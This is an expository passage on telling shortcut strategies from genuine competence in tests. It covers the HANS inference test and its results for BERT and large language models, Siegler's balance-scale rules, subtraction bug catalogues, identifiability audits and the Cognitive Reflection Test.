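The *lexical overlap* rule predicts "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, in any order. The *subsequence* rule requires the hypothesis to be an unbroken run of words from the premise, and the *constituent* rule requires it to be a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. Each rule is a special case of the one before it.

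| Rule | Pair on which the rule is right | Pair on which the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The judge was paid by the actor. → The actor paid the judge. | The actor was paid by the judge. → The actor paid the judge. |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

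Training on MNLI encourages a model to learn these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. The counts were 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence rule, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent rule. The 261 exceptions to the lexical overlap rule may do little to discourage it, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could handle those with a second shortcut about negation and still apply the overlap rule to everything else. However, the strict form of the lexical overlap rule applies to fewer than one in a hundred MNLI training pairs. If models do follow it, they have probably extended it from a looser pattern, in which pairs that share more words are more likely to be labeled "entailment".

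HANS has ten sentence templates for each rule, five that support it and five that contradict it. A template is a pattern such as "The N1 near the N2 V → The N2 V", which a program fills in with nouns and verbs. Each of the 30 templates produced 1,000 pairs, giving 15,000 aligned items and 15,000 conflict items. The researchers made sure that items for a broad rule did not also fit a narrower one. They also chose words that made every sentence plausible, since a model could reject "The book read the student" without comparing it with the other sentence in the pair. Where a template depended on how a particular verb behaves, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction.

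### Reading a test with only two labels

HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which fits "neutral", but the sentence suggests that the actor didn't, which fits "contradiction". When a model trained on three labels answers "contradiction" or "neutral", the scorer counts either as "non-entailment".

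Every error on a conflict item therefore matches the lure, so the even-spread formula does not apply. Evidence for a shortcut has to come from comparing the two halves of the test.

| | Aligned items | Conflict items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rule-follower | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Competent reader | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Guessing and following the three rules both produce about 50% accuracy on the whole test, so the overall score can't distinguish them. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) treats poor performance on HANS as a sign that a model is probably using the rules. That inference is safe only when the poor performance is confined to the conflict items and accuracy on them is well below 50%, because a model that simply couldn't interpret the sentences would be expected to score about 50% on those items.

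McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI. DA compares the words of the two sentences and ignores their order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN receives each sentence with its grammatical structure marked. BERT, then among the best language models, was trained on a huge amount of ordinary text before MNLI. The last three columns show accuracy on aligned items, then on conflict items.

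| | MNLI test | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% / 1% | 100% / 2% | 97% / 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% / 1% | 100% / 2% | 99% / 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% / 2% | 96% / 6% | 93% / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% / 16% | 99% / 4% | 98% / 16% |

All four are close to the rule-follower. The thousands of items make this look more certain than it is, because a model may treat all 1,000 pairs from one template alike, which in effect makes them a single question. But the result holds up if we count templates instead. BERT scored 39% or less on fourteen of the fifteen conflict templates and about 50% on the other. If it had been equally likely to lean either way on each template, it would score below half on at least fourteen only about once in 2,000 tries.

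Two numbers summarise a model's results. The first is the average of its accuracy on the two halves, which measures how well it tells entailment from non-entailment. A model that answers "entailment" on a share p of the items, whatever the right label, scores p on the aligned half and 1 − p on the conflict half, so its average is always 50%. The second is the difference between the halves. Suppose a model follows the rule on a share s of the items and reads the rest properly, with accuracy a on both halves. Then

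aligned accuracy = s + (1 − s)a

conflict accuracy = (1 − s)a

and subtracting the second from the first leaves s. For BERT, s comes to 79% on lexical overlap items, 95% on subsequence items and 82% on constituent items.

A model that answers "entailment" to everything, without comparing any words, also has a difference of 100 points. HANS can't distinguish such a model from one that matches words, because every hypothesis in it repeats words from its premise. Ordinary MNLI items can, since a constant answer would be right on only about a third of them, and BERT was right on 84%. BERT may still have tended to answer "entailment" to short, simple sentences like those in HANS, but some MNLI items count against this. McCoy and two other colleagues later trained many copies of BERT, and the MNLI items that every copy got wrong included some long sentence pairs with heavily overlapping words and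 a label other than entailment.

Human results on this test are an example of plain error. McCoy and colleagues recruited participants online and kept the 95 who passed some simple checks. These participants averaged 76%, well below the 92% that an earlier study had found for the same kind of participant on MNLI. They scored about the same on aligned items (75%) and conflict items (77%), so the sentences were hard for them but did not bias them towards answering "entailment". Three linguists who did not know the test averaged 97%.

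### Had the models merely seen too few such sentences?

BERT's errors are too one-sided to come only from a lack of training on these constructions, which suggests that it also relied on a shortcut. It probably had the grammar it needed. McCoy and colleagues point to an earlier finding that BERT can match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. Yet it scored 0% on pairs that only swap the two, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

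The researchers then added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the MNLI training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT and ESIM now scored 100% on nearly every part of HANS, and their MNLI accuracy rose slightly. DA still got only 26% of the lexical overlap conflict items right, as expected of a model that has no information about word order. So BERT and ESIM had been capable of the task, but their ordinary training had not led them to do it.

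But a model could also score 100% by memorising which templates go with which label. To check for this, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the 30 templates and testing on those six. The table shows some of BERT's results.

| Withheld template | Right answer | MNLI only | MNLI plus other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
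| "The banker that thanked the judge saw the doctor" → "The judge saw the doctor" | Non-entailment | 1% | 93% |
| "The managers near the scientist shouted" → "The scientist shouted" | Non-entailment | 6% | 39% |
| "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" → "The judges saw the athlete" | Entailment | 98% | 20% |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" → "The banker ran" | Entailment | 100% | 3% |
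| Passive premise, roles kept | Entailment | 100% | 0% |
| Passive premise, roles reversed | Non-entailment | 0% | 0% |

The swapped pairs are the best evidence against the lack-of-practice explanation. BERT went from 0% to 100% on them without training on any pair from that template. Training on other sentences evidently corrected the problem, which is consistent with BERT having relied on a general rule about shared words.

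The aligned rows are less encouraging, because the extra training weakened one shortcut but apparently taught another. The swapped pairs and the pairs about the athlete and the judges were withheld in the same run, and in both the nouns change places between premise and hypothesis. A new rule, "if the nouns change places and the premise is not passive, answer non-entailment", would get the swapped pairs right and the athlete pairs wrong, which is roughly what BERT did. The pattern is clearer with passives. When training included only passives with one answer, whether "entailment" or "non-entailment", BERT got every passive with the other answer wrong.

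It also helped somewhat beyond the templates. On a separate set of comparisons of the form "X is not more nasty than Y", which have different vocabulary and often make little sense, BERT's accuracy on conflict items rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The models may well have learned the rules because their training data contained too few contradicting examples. That would explain where the shortcut came from without changing the conclusion that the models were using one.

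### One hundred copies of BERT

The 2019 results for BERT came from a single trained copy. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT on MNLI. The copies differed only in the order of the training pairs and in the random starting values of the small final layer that picks a label. Their accuracy on MNLI was similar, between 83.6% and 84.8%, but their results on HANS varied more.

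| | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, aligned | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| Lexical overlap, conflict | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subsequence, conflict | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent, conflict | 3% | 13% | 24% |

On the swapped pairs alone, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The copy in the original study scored 16% on lexical overlap conflict items, about one standard deviation below the mean. Showing that one kind of model relies on word overlap less than another requires testing several copies of each, since a gap of 20 or 30 points on these items could be luck. The broader conclusion about BERT holds for every copy. Even the best copy scored about 40 points lower on lexical overlap conflict items than on aligned ones, and no copy came near 50% on the other two rules' conflict items.

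*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined the same 100 copies and found that, for every rule, accuracy on the conflict items was negatively correlated with accuracy on the aligned items. We would expect this if the copies differed mainly in how often they followed the rule, because in the equations above a larger s raises aligned accuracy and lowers conflict accuracy. A larger a raises both, so the two accuracies should have risen together if the copies had differed mainly in reading ability.

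The copies that did not follow the rule were mostly distinguishing the two kinds of pair. A negative correlation would also appear if some copies were more inclined to answer "non-entailment" regardless of meaning, but then they would lose a point on the aligned items for each point gained on the conflict items. On lexical overlap, the best copy scored 50 points higher than the worst on conflict items, while aligned accuracy varied by only 5 points across all the copies.

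The results for the constituent rule are harder to interpret, because copies that did well on its conflict items tended to do worse on MNLI. Juneja and colleagues sorted the copies into two groups by blending the internal settings of pairs of copies and measuring how much the error rose in the blends. The smaller group, with 12 copies, averaged 10% on lexical overlap conflict items, compared with 30% in the larger group, but the copies that did best on constituent conflict items tended to be in the smaller group. The researchers conjecture that these copies avoided the constituent rule because they had failed to learn about constituents at all. This is plausible but incomplete, because a model that matched words regardless of grammar would still answer "entailment" on those items. Separating overlapping rules like these requires items on which each rule gives a different answer.

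### Large language models

BERT needed thousands of labelled pairs to learn the task, while later models could attempt it from instructions or a few solved examples in the prompt. With these prompted models, MNLI is no longer the obvious source of the shortcut, but increasing model size alone did not solve the problem. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a finding that GPT-3 and the much smaller RoBERTa did about equally well on HANS after training on MNLI.

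Prompted models also tend to favour one label. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a 530-billion-parameter model that strongly favoured one of the two answers when the prompt contained no examples. With two examples, its overall accuracy on HANS was 70.2%. Using only "entailment" pairs as the two examples raised this to 73%, and adding examples while moving the threshold between the two answers raised it to 78.6%. Some of the original errors therefore came from a label preference that a tester could adjust without teaching the model any grammar.

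Overall accuracy hides a model's preference for one label. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HANS and four other inference tests. The models did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with even one, and larger models beat smaller ones. Almost no HANS items overlapped with the training text the researchers checked, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. But the gains could reflect better reading, a weaker preference for one label or both, because the researchers did not report the two halves of HANS separately. They also checked by hand 40 MNLI answers from the largest Llama model that had been scored as wrong, and in every case the right label was open to some interpretation. Such errors are neither shortcut errors nor plain ones, and a test built from templates largely avoids them.

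Yuan and colleagues, whose negation test appeared earlier, did report the halves separately. Their collection, Shortcut Suite, includes HANS items for all three rules. The table shows results for the constituent rule, which was the hardest for most models. The last two columns show the average of the two accuracies and the difference between them.

| | Aligned | Conflict | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
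| GPT-4, direct answer | 96.7% | 80.0% | 88% | 17 |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 96.0% | 94.0% | 95% | 2 |
| GPT-3.5, direct answer | 67.5% | 40.2% | 54% | 27 |
| GPT-3.5, with three MNLI examples | 96.7% | 9.3% | 53% | 87 |
| Llama 3 70B, direct answer | 83.9% | 11.1% | 48% | 73 |
| Llama 3 70B, step-by-step reasoning | 48.5% | 71.6% | 60% | −23 |
| Mistral 7B, direct answer | 48.8% | 75.9% | 62% | −27 |

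GPT-4 was by far the best, and it scored 100% on the lexical overlap conflict items, where BERT had averaged 28%. Adding examples from MNLI mostly made GPT-3.5 answer "entailment" more often, and it remained about as bad at telling the pairs apart. Its average accuracy hardly changed, even though its conflict accuracy fell from 40.2% to 9.3%, which on its own would look like a collapse into shortcut use. When Yuan and colleagues took the examples from the shortcut items themselves, conflict accuracy was 35.0%, still a little below the score with no examples.

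Mistral 7B shows the opposite preference. It scored 96.2% on lexical overlap conflict items but only 53.9% on the aligned ones, so the high score isn't good evidence of excellent reading. The three-label prompt may explain some of this gap. A model that picks at random among "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral" will be right on 33% of aligned items and 67% of conflict items, because two of the three labels count as "non-entailment".

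HANS alone cannot detect a model that always answers "entailment", as ChatGLM3, a small open model, probably did. With three examples in the prompt, it scored 100% on every aligned set and 0% on every conflict set, exactly as a rule-follower would. But it scored 35.6% on ordinary MNLI items, barely more than it would have got by answering "entailment" every time. Under the same conditions, Llama 2 70B had almost the same pattern on HANS, with conflict accuracy of 1.6% to 3.6%. It scored 57.8% on the ordinary items, so it at least used other labels there, and a word-matching rule is a more credible explanation for its HANS results.

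Yuan and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. GPT-4's results on constituent items clearly support this. Llama 3 70B's results support it only partly, since its conflict accuracy rose by 60 points but its aligned accuracy fell by 35. On the subsequence items, reasoning lowered GPT-4's conflict accuracy from 73.5% to 61.3%.

The written reasoning also includes errors that are hard to classify. One model had to decide whether "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers" implies that the managers introduced the bankers. It restated the premise as if the doctors believed *that* the managers had done so, and answered "entailment". If the reasoning can be trusted, the model misread the grammar and happened to reach the same answer that word matching would give. With only two labels, the scorer can't distinguish this misreading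 from word matching.

These models are several generations old, and more recent studies of HANS mostly concern small models or new training methods. In *UNMASK* (2026), three newly trained copies of BERT still averaged 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent conflict items. PoE, a method for reducing bias, raised these figures to 54.3%, 15.3% and 29.0% and kept accuracy on aligned items above 97%. LEACE, another method, scored higher than PoE on the subsequence and constituent conflict items (35.8% and 34.3%), but its aligned accuracy fell to 72.2%, so part of its apparent gain came from answering "entailment" less often. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI together with general guidance about the task in ordinary language. The guidance improved accuracy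 on HANS, mostly on the conflict items.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) located components of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, that help it connect separated parts of a sentence. Strengthening them raised its accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%. The paper presents this as evidence that those components help with inference, but it reports only overall accuracy. At 52.3%, Gemma could have been guessing or following a word-matching rule almost perfectly. The 2.6-point gain could come from better grammar or from a small change in how often it answers "entailment".

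*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) looked for a similar shortcut in metaphor and found that models usually drew inferences more accurately when the premise and hypothesis shared more words. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a result from HANS, because the pairs with less overlap were paraphrases and may have been harder for other reasons.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) used sentences with clauses nested inside one another, as in its title. Some described plausible events and others implausible ones, so a model that guessed from what usually happens would do better on the plausible sentences. At the highest of six complexity levels, Claude without extended reasoning answered 80.9% of the easy questions correctly for plausible sentences and 43.0% for implausible ones. On hard questions, the figures were 18.0% and 15.6%, and Claude seems to have lost track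 of the structure whether or not the events made sense.

With extended reasoning, Claude's scores on the easy questions rose to 94.6% and 91.9%, nearly closing the gap between plausible and implausible sentences. Its scores on the hard questions rose to about 60% for both kinds of sentence, which leaves many errors that a preference for plausible events does not explain. Gemini and DeepSeek models, by contrast, gained more from reasoning on the plausible sentences than on the implausible ones.

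## Test sets on which each faulty rule fails differently

A model that keeps choosing the lure might be following any of several faulty rules, and correcting one may not correct the others. Psychologists had the same difficulty in the 1970s when they tried to infer how children were thinking from their wrong answers. They mixed several types of problem so that each suspected rule would produce its own pattern of right and wrong answers.

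### Siegler's balance-scale problems

In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler published a study using a task devised by Inhelder and Piaget. A child looks at a balance scale with weights on one peg of each arm. A pin holds the scale still, and the child predicts whether it will tip left, tip right or balance when the pin is removed. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the centre and compare the two products, called torques.

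Siegler interviewed children about their methods and then designed problems whose answers alone would reveal those methods, as Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007) recount in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*. He proposed four rules. Children using Rule I compare the numbers of weights and ignore distance. Those using Rule II also compare distances, but only when the numbers of weights are equal. Those using Rule III always consider both, and guess when the two point to different sides. Rule IV is the correct method.

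The table gives an example of each problem type, where "4 at 2" means four weights on the second peg from the centre. The percentages are the accuracy each rule predicts, as listed in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015).

| Problem type | Left side | Right side | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 at 2 | 3 at 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
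| Weight | 4 at 2 | 2 at 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance | 3 at 1 | 3 at 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conflict-weight | 4 at 2 | 2 at 3 | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Conflict-distance | 3 at 1 | 2 at 3 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Conflict-balance | 3 at 2 | 2 at 3 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |

On conflict-weight problems, a child using Rule III does worse than one using Rule I, despite understanding more. Siegler calls these "conflict" problems because weight and distance point to different sides, but they are aligned items for a child who goes by weight, since the heavier side does go down. A test of only these problems would rank the children in the wrong order.

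The total score on a mixed test can also mislead. Siegler used 24 problems, four of each type. Rule II gets 16 of them right. Rule III gets the 12 simple problems right and, on average, 4 of the 12 conflict problems, which also makes 16.

### Guessing and consistent mistakes

The conflict problems separate these two rules because a child who guesses on all 12 should choose the heavier side about 4 times, while a child using Rule II chooses it every time. Siegler credited a child with a rule if fewer than four of the 24 answers differed from the rule's predictions (McClelland and Jenkins, 1991, in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*). About 90% of the children fitted one of the four rules. To pass as a Rule II user, a child who guessed on the conflict problems and got the rest right would have to choose the heavier side at least 9 times out of 12, which happens about once in 260 tries.

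Counting discrepancies is less reliable for separating Rules I and II, which differ only on the four distance problems. A child who gets two of those right and answers by weight on all the other problems differs from each rule on two answers. *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997) argues that the cut-off is arbitrary and proposes a statistical test instead.

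Latent class analysis assumes that the children fall into a few groups, and that everyone in a group has the same chance of giving each answer to a given problem. It estimates the sizes of the groups and these chances from the data. The probability of a whole set of answers r is

P(r) = Σ P(c) × P(r₁ | c) × P(r₂ | c) × …

where the sum runs over the groups c, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the answers to the separate problems. Suppose 40% of children choose the heavier side on 95% of conflict problems, and the other 60% guess. The chance that a randomly chosen child picks the heavier side three times running is 0.4 × 0.95³ + 0.6 × (1/3)³ = 0.365, and 94% of the children who do so come from the first group. The model thus allows for someone who follows a wrong rule but occasionally slips, without treating the slips as evidence of guessing.

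A child can also look like a guesser because the tester has overlooked a rule. Some children add the number of weights to the distance on each side and compare the sums. If addition solves 4 of the 12 conflict problems, a child who adds gets the same score as a guesser would on average. Hofman and colleagues therefore divide each conflict type into problems that addition solves and problems that it doesn't. A child who adds scores 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second, while a guesser averages 33% on both.

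A single balance-scale problem can draw a different wrong answer from each faulty rule. With 4 weights at distance 1 on the left and 2 at distance 3 on the right, a child who compares only the weights says "left". A child who adds weight and distance says "balance", because both sums are 5. The correct answer is "right", because the torques are 4 and 6. Siegler's original list had no addition rule, but Jansen and colleagues report that methods of this kind were among the most common in children of 11 and over, so some children who seemed to be guessing were probably adding.

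A good match between a child's answers and a rule does not show that the child was applying the rule. *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task* (Schapiro and McClelland, 2009) cites evidence that children are more likely to give the answer a more advanced rule predicts when the torques differ by more. A strict rule about which side is greater would ignore the size of the difference. The paper's simulated network has no explicit rules, only connections whose strengths change gradually, yet it reproduced nearly all the data from a study of children moving from Rule I to Rule II.

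How well distinct rules explain children's answers may depend on how the children take the test. Hofman and colleagues compared statistical models on two data sets. Distinct rules best explained the answers of 779 children who took a paper test. For 808 children who played an online version with feedback, rewards and a time limit, the best model combined rules with an effect of the size of the torque difference.

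### Subtraction bugs and programming misconceptions

Brown and Burton (1978) applied similar reasoning to arithmetic in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*. They represented subtraction as a network of small procedures and looked for faulty versions, or "bugs", that would explain a student's mistakes. On 52 − 38, a student who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column writes 26, while one who borrows for the units but forgets to reduce the tens writes 24. Both students would get 58 − 32 right, because it needs no borrowing.

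Because students can write any number, an answer is less likely to match a bug by coincidence than on a three-option test. But there are many more possible bugs, and a student may have several at once. In 1980, Brown and Van Lehn reported that their group had used two diagnostic programs, BUGGY and DEBUGGY, on thousands of students' work and compiled an extensive catalogue of bugs. Even so, Orey and Burton (1992) wrote in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that such systems failed to diagnose about half of children. An undiagnosed child might be careless, keep changing methods or have an uncatalogued bug.

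In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin (2026) built a test for language models from a catalogue of 30 misconceptions about Python. Each misconception has one four-option question and one true/false question, both with a wrong answer that matches the misconception. For example, Python skips the second side of an "and" if the first is false, but some beginners think it always evaluates both. One question has a program that checks whether a list is non-empty and whether its first element is 1. The list is empty, so the program skips the second check and prints "safe". A beginner with the misconception expects an error from looking up an element that doesn't exist. The other two options are a different printed message and a different kind of error.

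The 13 models first tried to answer these questions. In a separate task, they received a description of the misconception and had to answer as if they held it. Yeltekin sorted only the answers from this second task into misconception answers, other wrong answers and right answers. The table shows five of the models.

| | Solving: right | Imitating: misconception answer | Imitating: other wrong answer | Imitating: right answer |
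|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 96.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 86.7% | 1.7% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 96.7% | 45.0% | 1.7% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 83.3% | 53.4% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3% | 38.3% | 6.7% | 55.0% |

In the imitation task, the misconception answer counts as correct. Claude Opus 5 gave that answer on 58 of the 60 questions (96.7%) when asked to, and on none of them when solving the questions normally. The imitation score measures how well the model can predict a beginner's mistake and is not evidence that it shares the misunderstanding.

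The two 7B models each got 10 questions wrong when solving, but the published results do not include how many of those errors were misconception answers. Even that number would be hard to interpret, because half of the questions are true/false and, as in HANS, any wrong answer to them counts as the misconception answer. All 8 of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's "other wrong" answers in the imitation task must therefore have come from the 30 four-option questions.

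The three-way split is still useful for interpreting failed imitations. Qwen2.5 7B gave the misconception answer 38.3% of the time, close to the 37.5% expected from guessing if each question has one such answer (half of the true/false questions and a quarter of the four-option ones). But it gave the right answer 55.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for guessing, and other wrong answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 25%. It apparently kept solving the questions instead of imitating the misconception. Yeltekin saw Qwen3-Coder do this in its written reasoning, which began with the misconception and then shifted to finding the right answer.

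Yeltekin suggests that models trained mainly on code are too strongly biased toward correct code to imitate mistakes. The gap between the two 30B models fits this explanation, but the 7B coding model gives more misconception answers than the 7B general model.

### The condition for separating two strategies

A test can tell two strategies apart only if they answer at least one item differently. Tests can easily fail this condition when one rule is a narrower version of the other. Suppose one person sorting post puts every brown envelope on the pile of bills. Another does this only with brown envelopes that have a window, and opens all the others. If every brown envelope in the test has a window, the two sorters make the same mistakes. To tell them apart, the test must include a brown envelope that has no window and doesn't contain a bill.

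Even then, the test set could not show whether the first sorter uses only the broad rule or both rules, because adding the narrow rule to the broad one changes no answers. HANS has the same limit, because a model that follows all three of the nested rules it tests gives the same answers as one that follows only lexical overlap.

Sometimes no test item can separate two faulty rules. Besides the addition rule, Jansen and colleagues describe a method in which children imagine moving the larger pile of weights outwards one peg at a time, removing one weight with each move, until the two sides have equal weights or equal distances. The children then compare whichever measure still differs. Each move lowers the number of weights by one and raises the distance by one, so their sum stays the same. Once the weights or distances are equal, the side with the larger sum must have the larger value on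 the other measure. The moving method therefore gives the same answer as addition on every conflict problem, and a tester would need evidence other than the children's answers to tell the two apart.

Response times can provide evidence that answers alone do not. Children whose answers fit Siegler's Rule II took longer than expected on conflict problems, where the rule requires them only to compare weights. They seem to notice the distances and then disregard them.

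### Checking a test before running any model

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, turn this condition into an "identifiability audit". Without having to run a model, testers list the strategies they want to distinguish, work out how each would answer the planned questions, and check whether the answers tell the strategies apart.

One example uses short logic problems. Given "Tom is a cat" and "All cats are animals", the statement "Tom is an animal" is true. A *target* edit changes the right answer. For example, replacing "Tom is a cat" with "Tom is tall" makes the answer unknown. A *sham* edit, such as adding "Ann is a dog", leaves the right answer unchanged. Including the original, each problem has three versions. The letters A, B and C can stand for true, false and unknown in six different orders, and the tester can either have the model write a letter or compare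 the probabilities it assigns to the letters. This gives 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 possible observations per problem.

The ideal strategy answers the original question correctly, changes its answer correctly after the target edit, and keeps its answer after the sham edit, regardless of the lettering or the method of reading the answer. Of the six faulty strategies, one never changes its answer, one changes it after any edit, one always gives the same letter, and one updates correctly only under some letterings. The other two fail when they have to write the letter.

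The audit records the answers each strategy would give on the planned test, groups strategies with identical answers, and checks whether any faulty strategy is in the same group as the ideal one. Luo and colleagues call each such match a collision.

| Observations collected | Groups | Faulty strategies that match the ideal one |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem only | 1 | 6 |
| Target edit added | 2 | 3 |
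| Sham edit added | 3 | 2 |
| Second way of reading answers added | 5 | 1 |
| All six letterings added | 7 | 0 |

All seven strategies give the same answer to the original problem, so no scoring formula can distinguish the ideal strategy from a faulty one using that problem alone. Asking more models, or the same model again, would not help. However, the first row covers only one problem with one lettering. A varied set of ordinary problems would soon expose a strategy that always says "A", but not one that goes wrong only after an edit.

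Luo and colleagues proved that a test can establish whether a model has some property only if it separates each strategy that has the property from each one that lacks it. The test doesn't have to separate every pair of strategies, and it needs to separate the faulty ones from one another only if the tester also wants to know what went wrong.

This allows a much smaller test. For each faulty strategy, the researchers list the observations on which it differs from the ideal one, then search for the smallest set that contains at least one observation from every list. Here two observations are enough, instead of 36. Twenty-six pairs work, for example a written answer after a target edit and a probability reading after a sham edit. But the short test relies on knowing exactly how each faulty strategy behaves, and a faulty strategy they did not consider could pass it.

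Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, got the original problem right in 232 of 576 sets of original, target and sham problems. In those 232 cases, they kept their answer after the sham edit 91.8% of the time but changed it correctly after the target edit only 16.8% of the time. They did both in 13.8% of those cases. In a second experiment, where the right answer changed in all six possible directions, accuracy was 62.0% on the originals and the success rate on the full three-part test was 32.4%.

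The low success rates do not all reflect poor reasoning, since Llama failed to give a usable written letter in 140 of 144 sets. The successes also need some caution, because in the first experiment the target edit always made the right answer "unknown" and differed from the sham edit in length and wording. A model might have used those differences to decide when to answer "unknown". The audit could not have revealed this strategy, because it was not among the seven.

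*LLM-IDEA* (2026) applies a similar check to DiscoverPhysics, a published benchmark in which models experiment on simulated worlds and try to explain their physics. Using only the benchmark's simulator, *LLM-IDEA* sorts the worlds by whether any permitted experiment could settle the claims that earn top marks, and whether the default experiment is enough. In a world with dark matter, even the default experiment can separate the number of hidden bodies from the strength of their effect, so *LLM-IDEA* attributes the models' low scores there to a lack of ability rather than inadequate evidence.

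## Puzzles and choices with a tempting wrong answer

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. Many people who hear this puzzle think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

The puzzle comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick published in 2005 to measure whether people check the first answer that occurs to them. The second puzzle says that five machines make five widgets in five minutes and asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The answer is five minutes, but "100 minutes" fits the pattern of the numbers. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. It covers half the lake after 47 days, but the tempting answer is 24. Each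 puzzle is a conflict item with a deliberately chosen lure. As with written subtraction, a blind guess will seldom match the lure, though someone who just repeats or halves a number from the question might give it.

### How the errors changed as models improved

Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 150 new puzzles, 50 of each kind, because the three original puzzles and their answers were probably in the language models' training data. In one new puzzle, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, and the tempting wrong answer is 40 cents. They gave the puzzles to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4 and to 455 people, after excluding 45 others who admitted to using a language model or other outside help. The table uses their labels, "intuitive" for cue-matching errors and "atypical" for other errors. Several of the atypical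 rates and the whole last column were calculated from the other figures.

| | Correct | Intuitive | Atypical | Share of errors on the lure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% | 89% |
| GPT-3 babbage | 15% | under 5% | over 80% | under 6% |
| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% | 64% | 25% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% | 84% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 37% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

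Davinci-003 was less accurate than the smaller GPT-3 model curie, but the small models mostly failed to understand the puzzles. For example, babbage answered that a cave that filled with bats in 60 days would be half full in about 10. Nearly all the small models' correct answers were to machine puzzles, and they seem to have been accidental. If seven people tailor seven jackets in seven hours, four people also need seven hours to tailor four jackets, so a model can be right by repeating the most frequent number. Davinci-003 understood the puzzles well enough to give the tempting wrong answers. As models grew, atypical errors were replaced first by intuitive errors and only later by correct answers.

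Hagendorff and colleagues suggest several causes for the sudden improvement with ChatGPT, including better training from human feedback and exposure to similar puzzles. The new models also wrote out their working in most answers, unlike the old ones. Size probably wasn't the cause, since OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by further training davinci-003.

### Shortcut or failed calculation

A plain error can also produce the intuitive answer. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, the ball's price is (total − difference)/2 and the lure is total − difference, so someone who sets up the right equation but forgets to divide by two gives the lure. Counting wrong answers can't distinguish this slip from a shortcut. The lily pad puzzle is better for this purpose because no obvious slip in the right method gives 24 instead of 47. Davinci-003 gave the lure on 84% of the lily pad puzzles and on every bat-and-ball puzzle,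 so forgetting to divide by two can't explain all of its intuitive answers.

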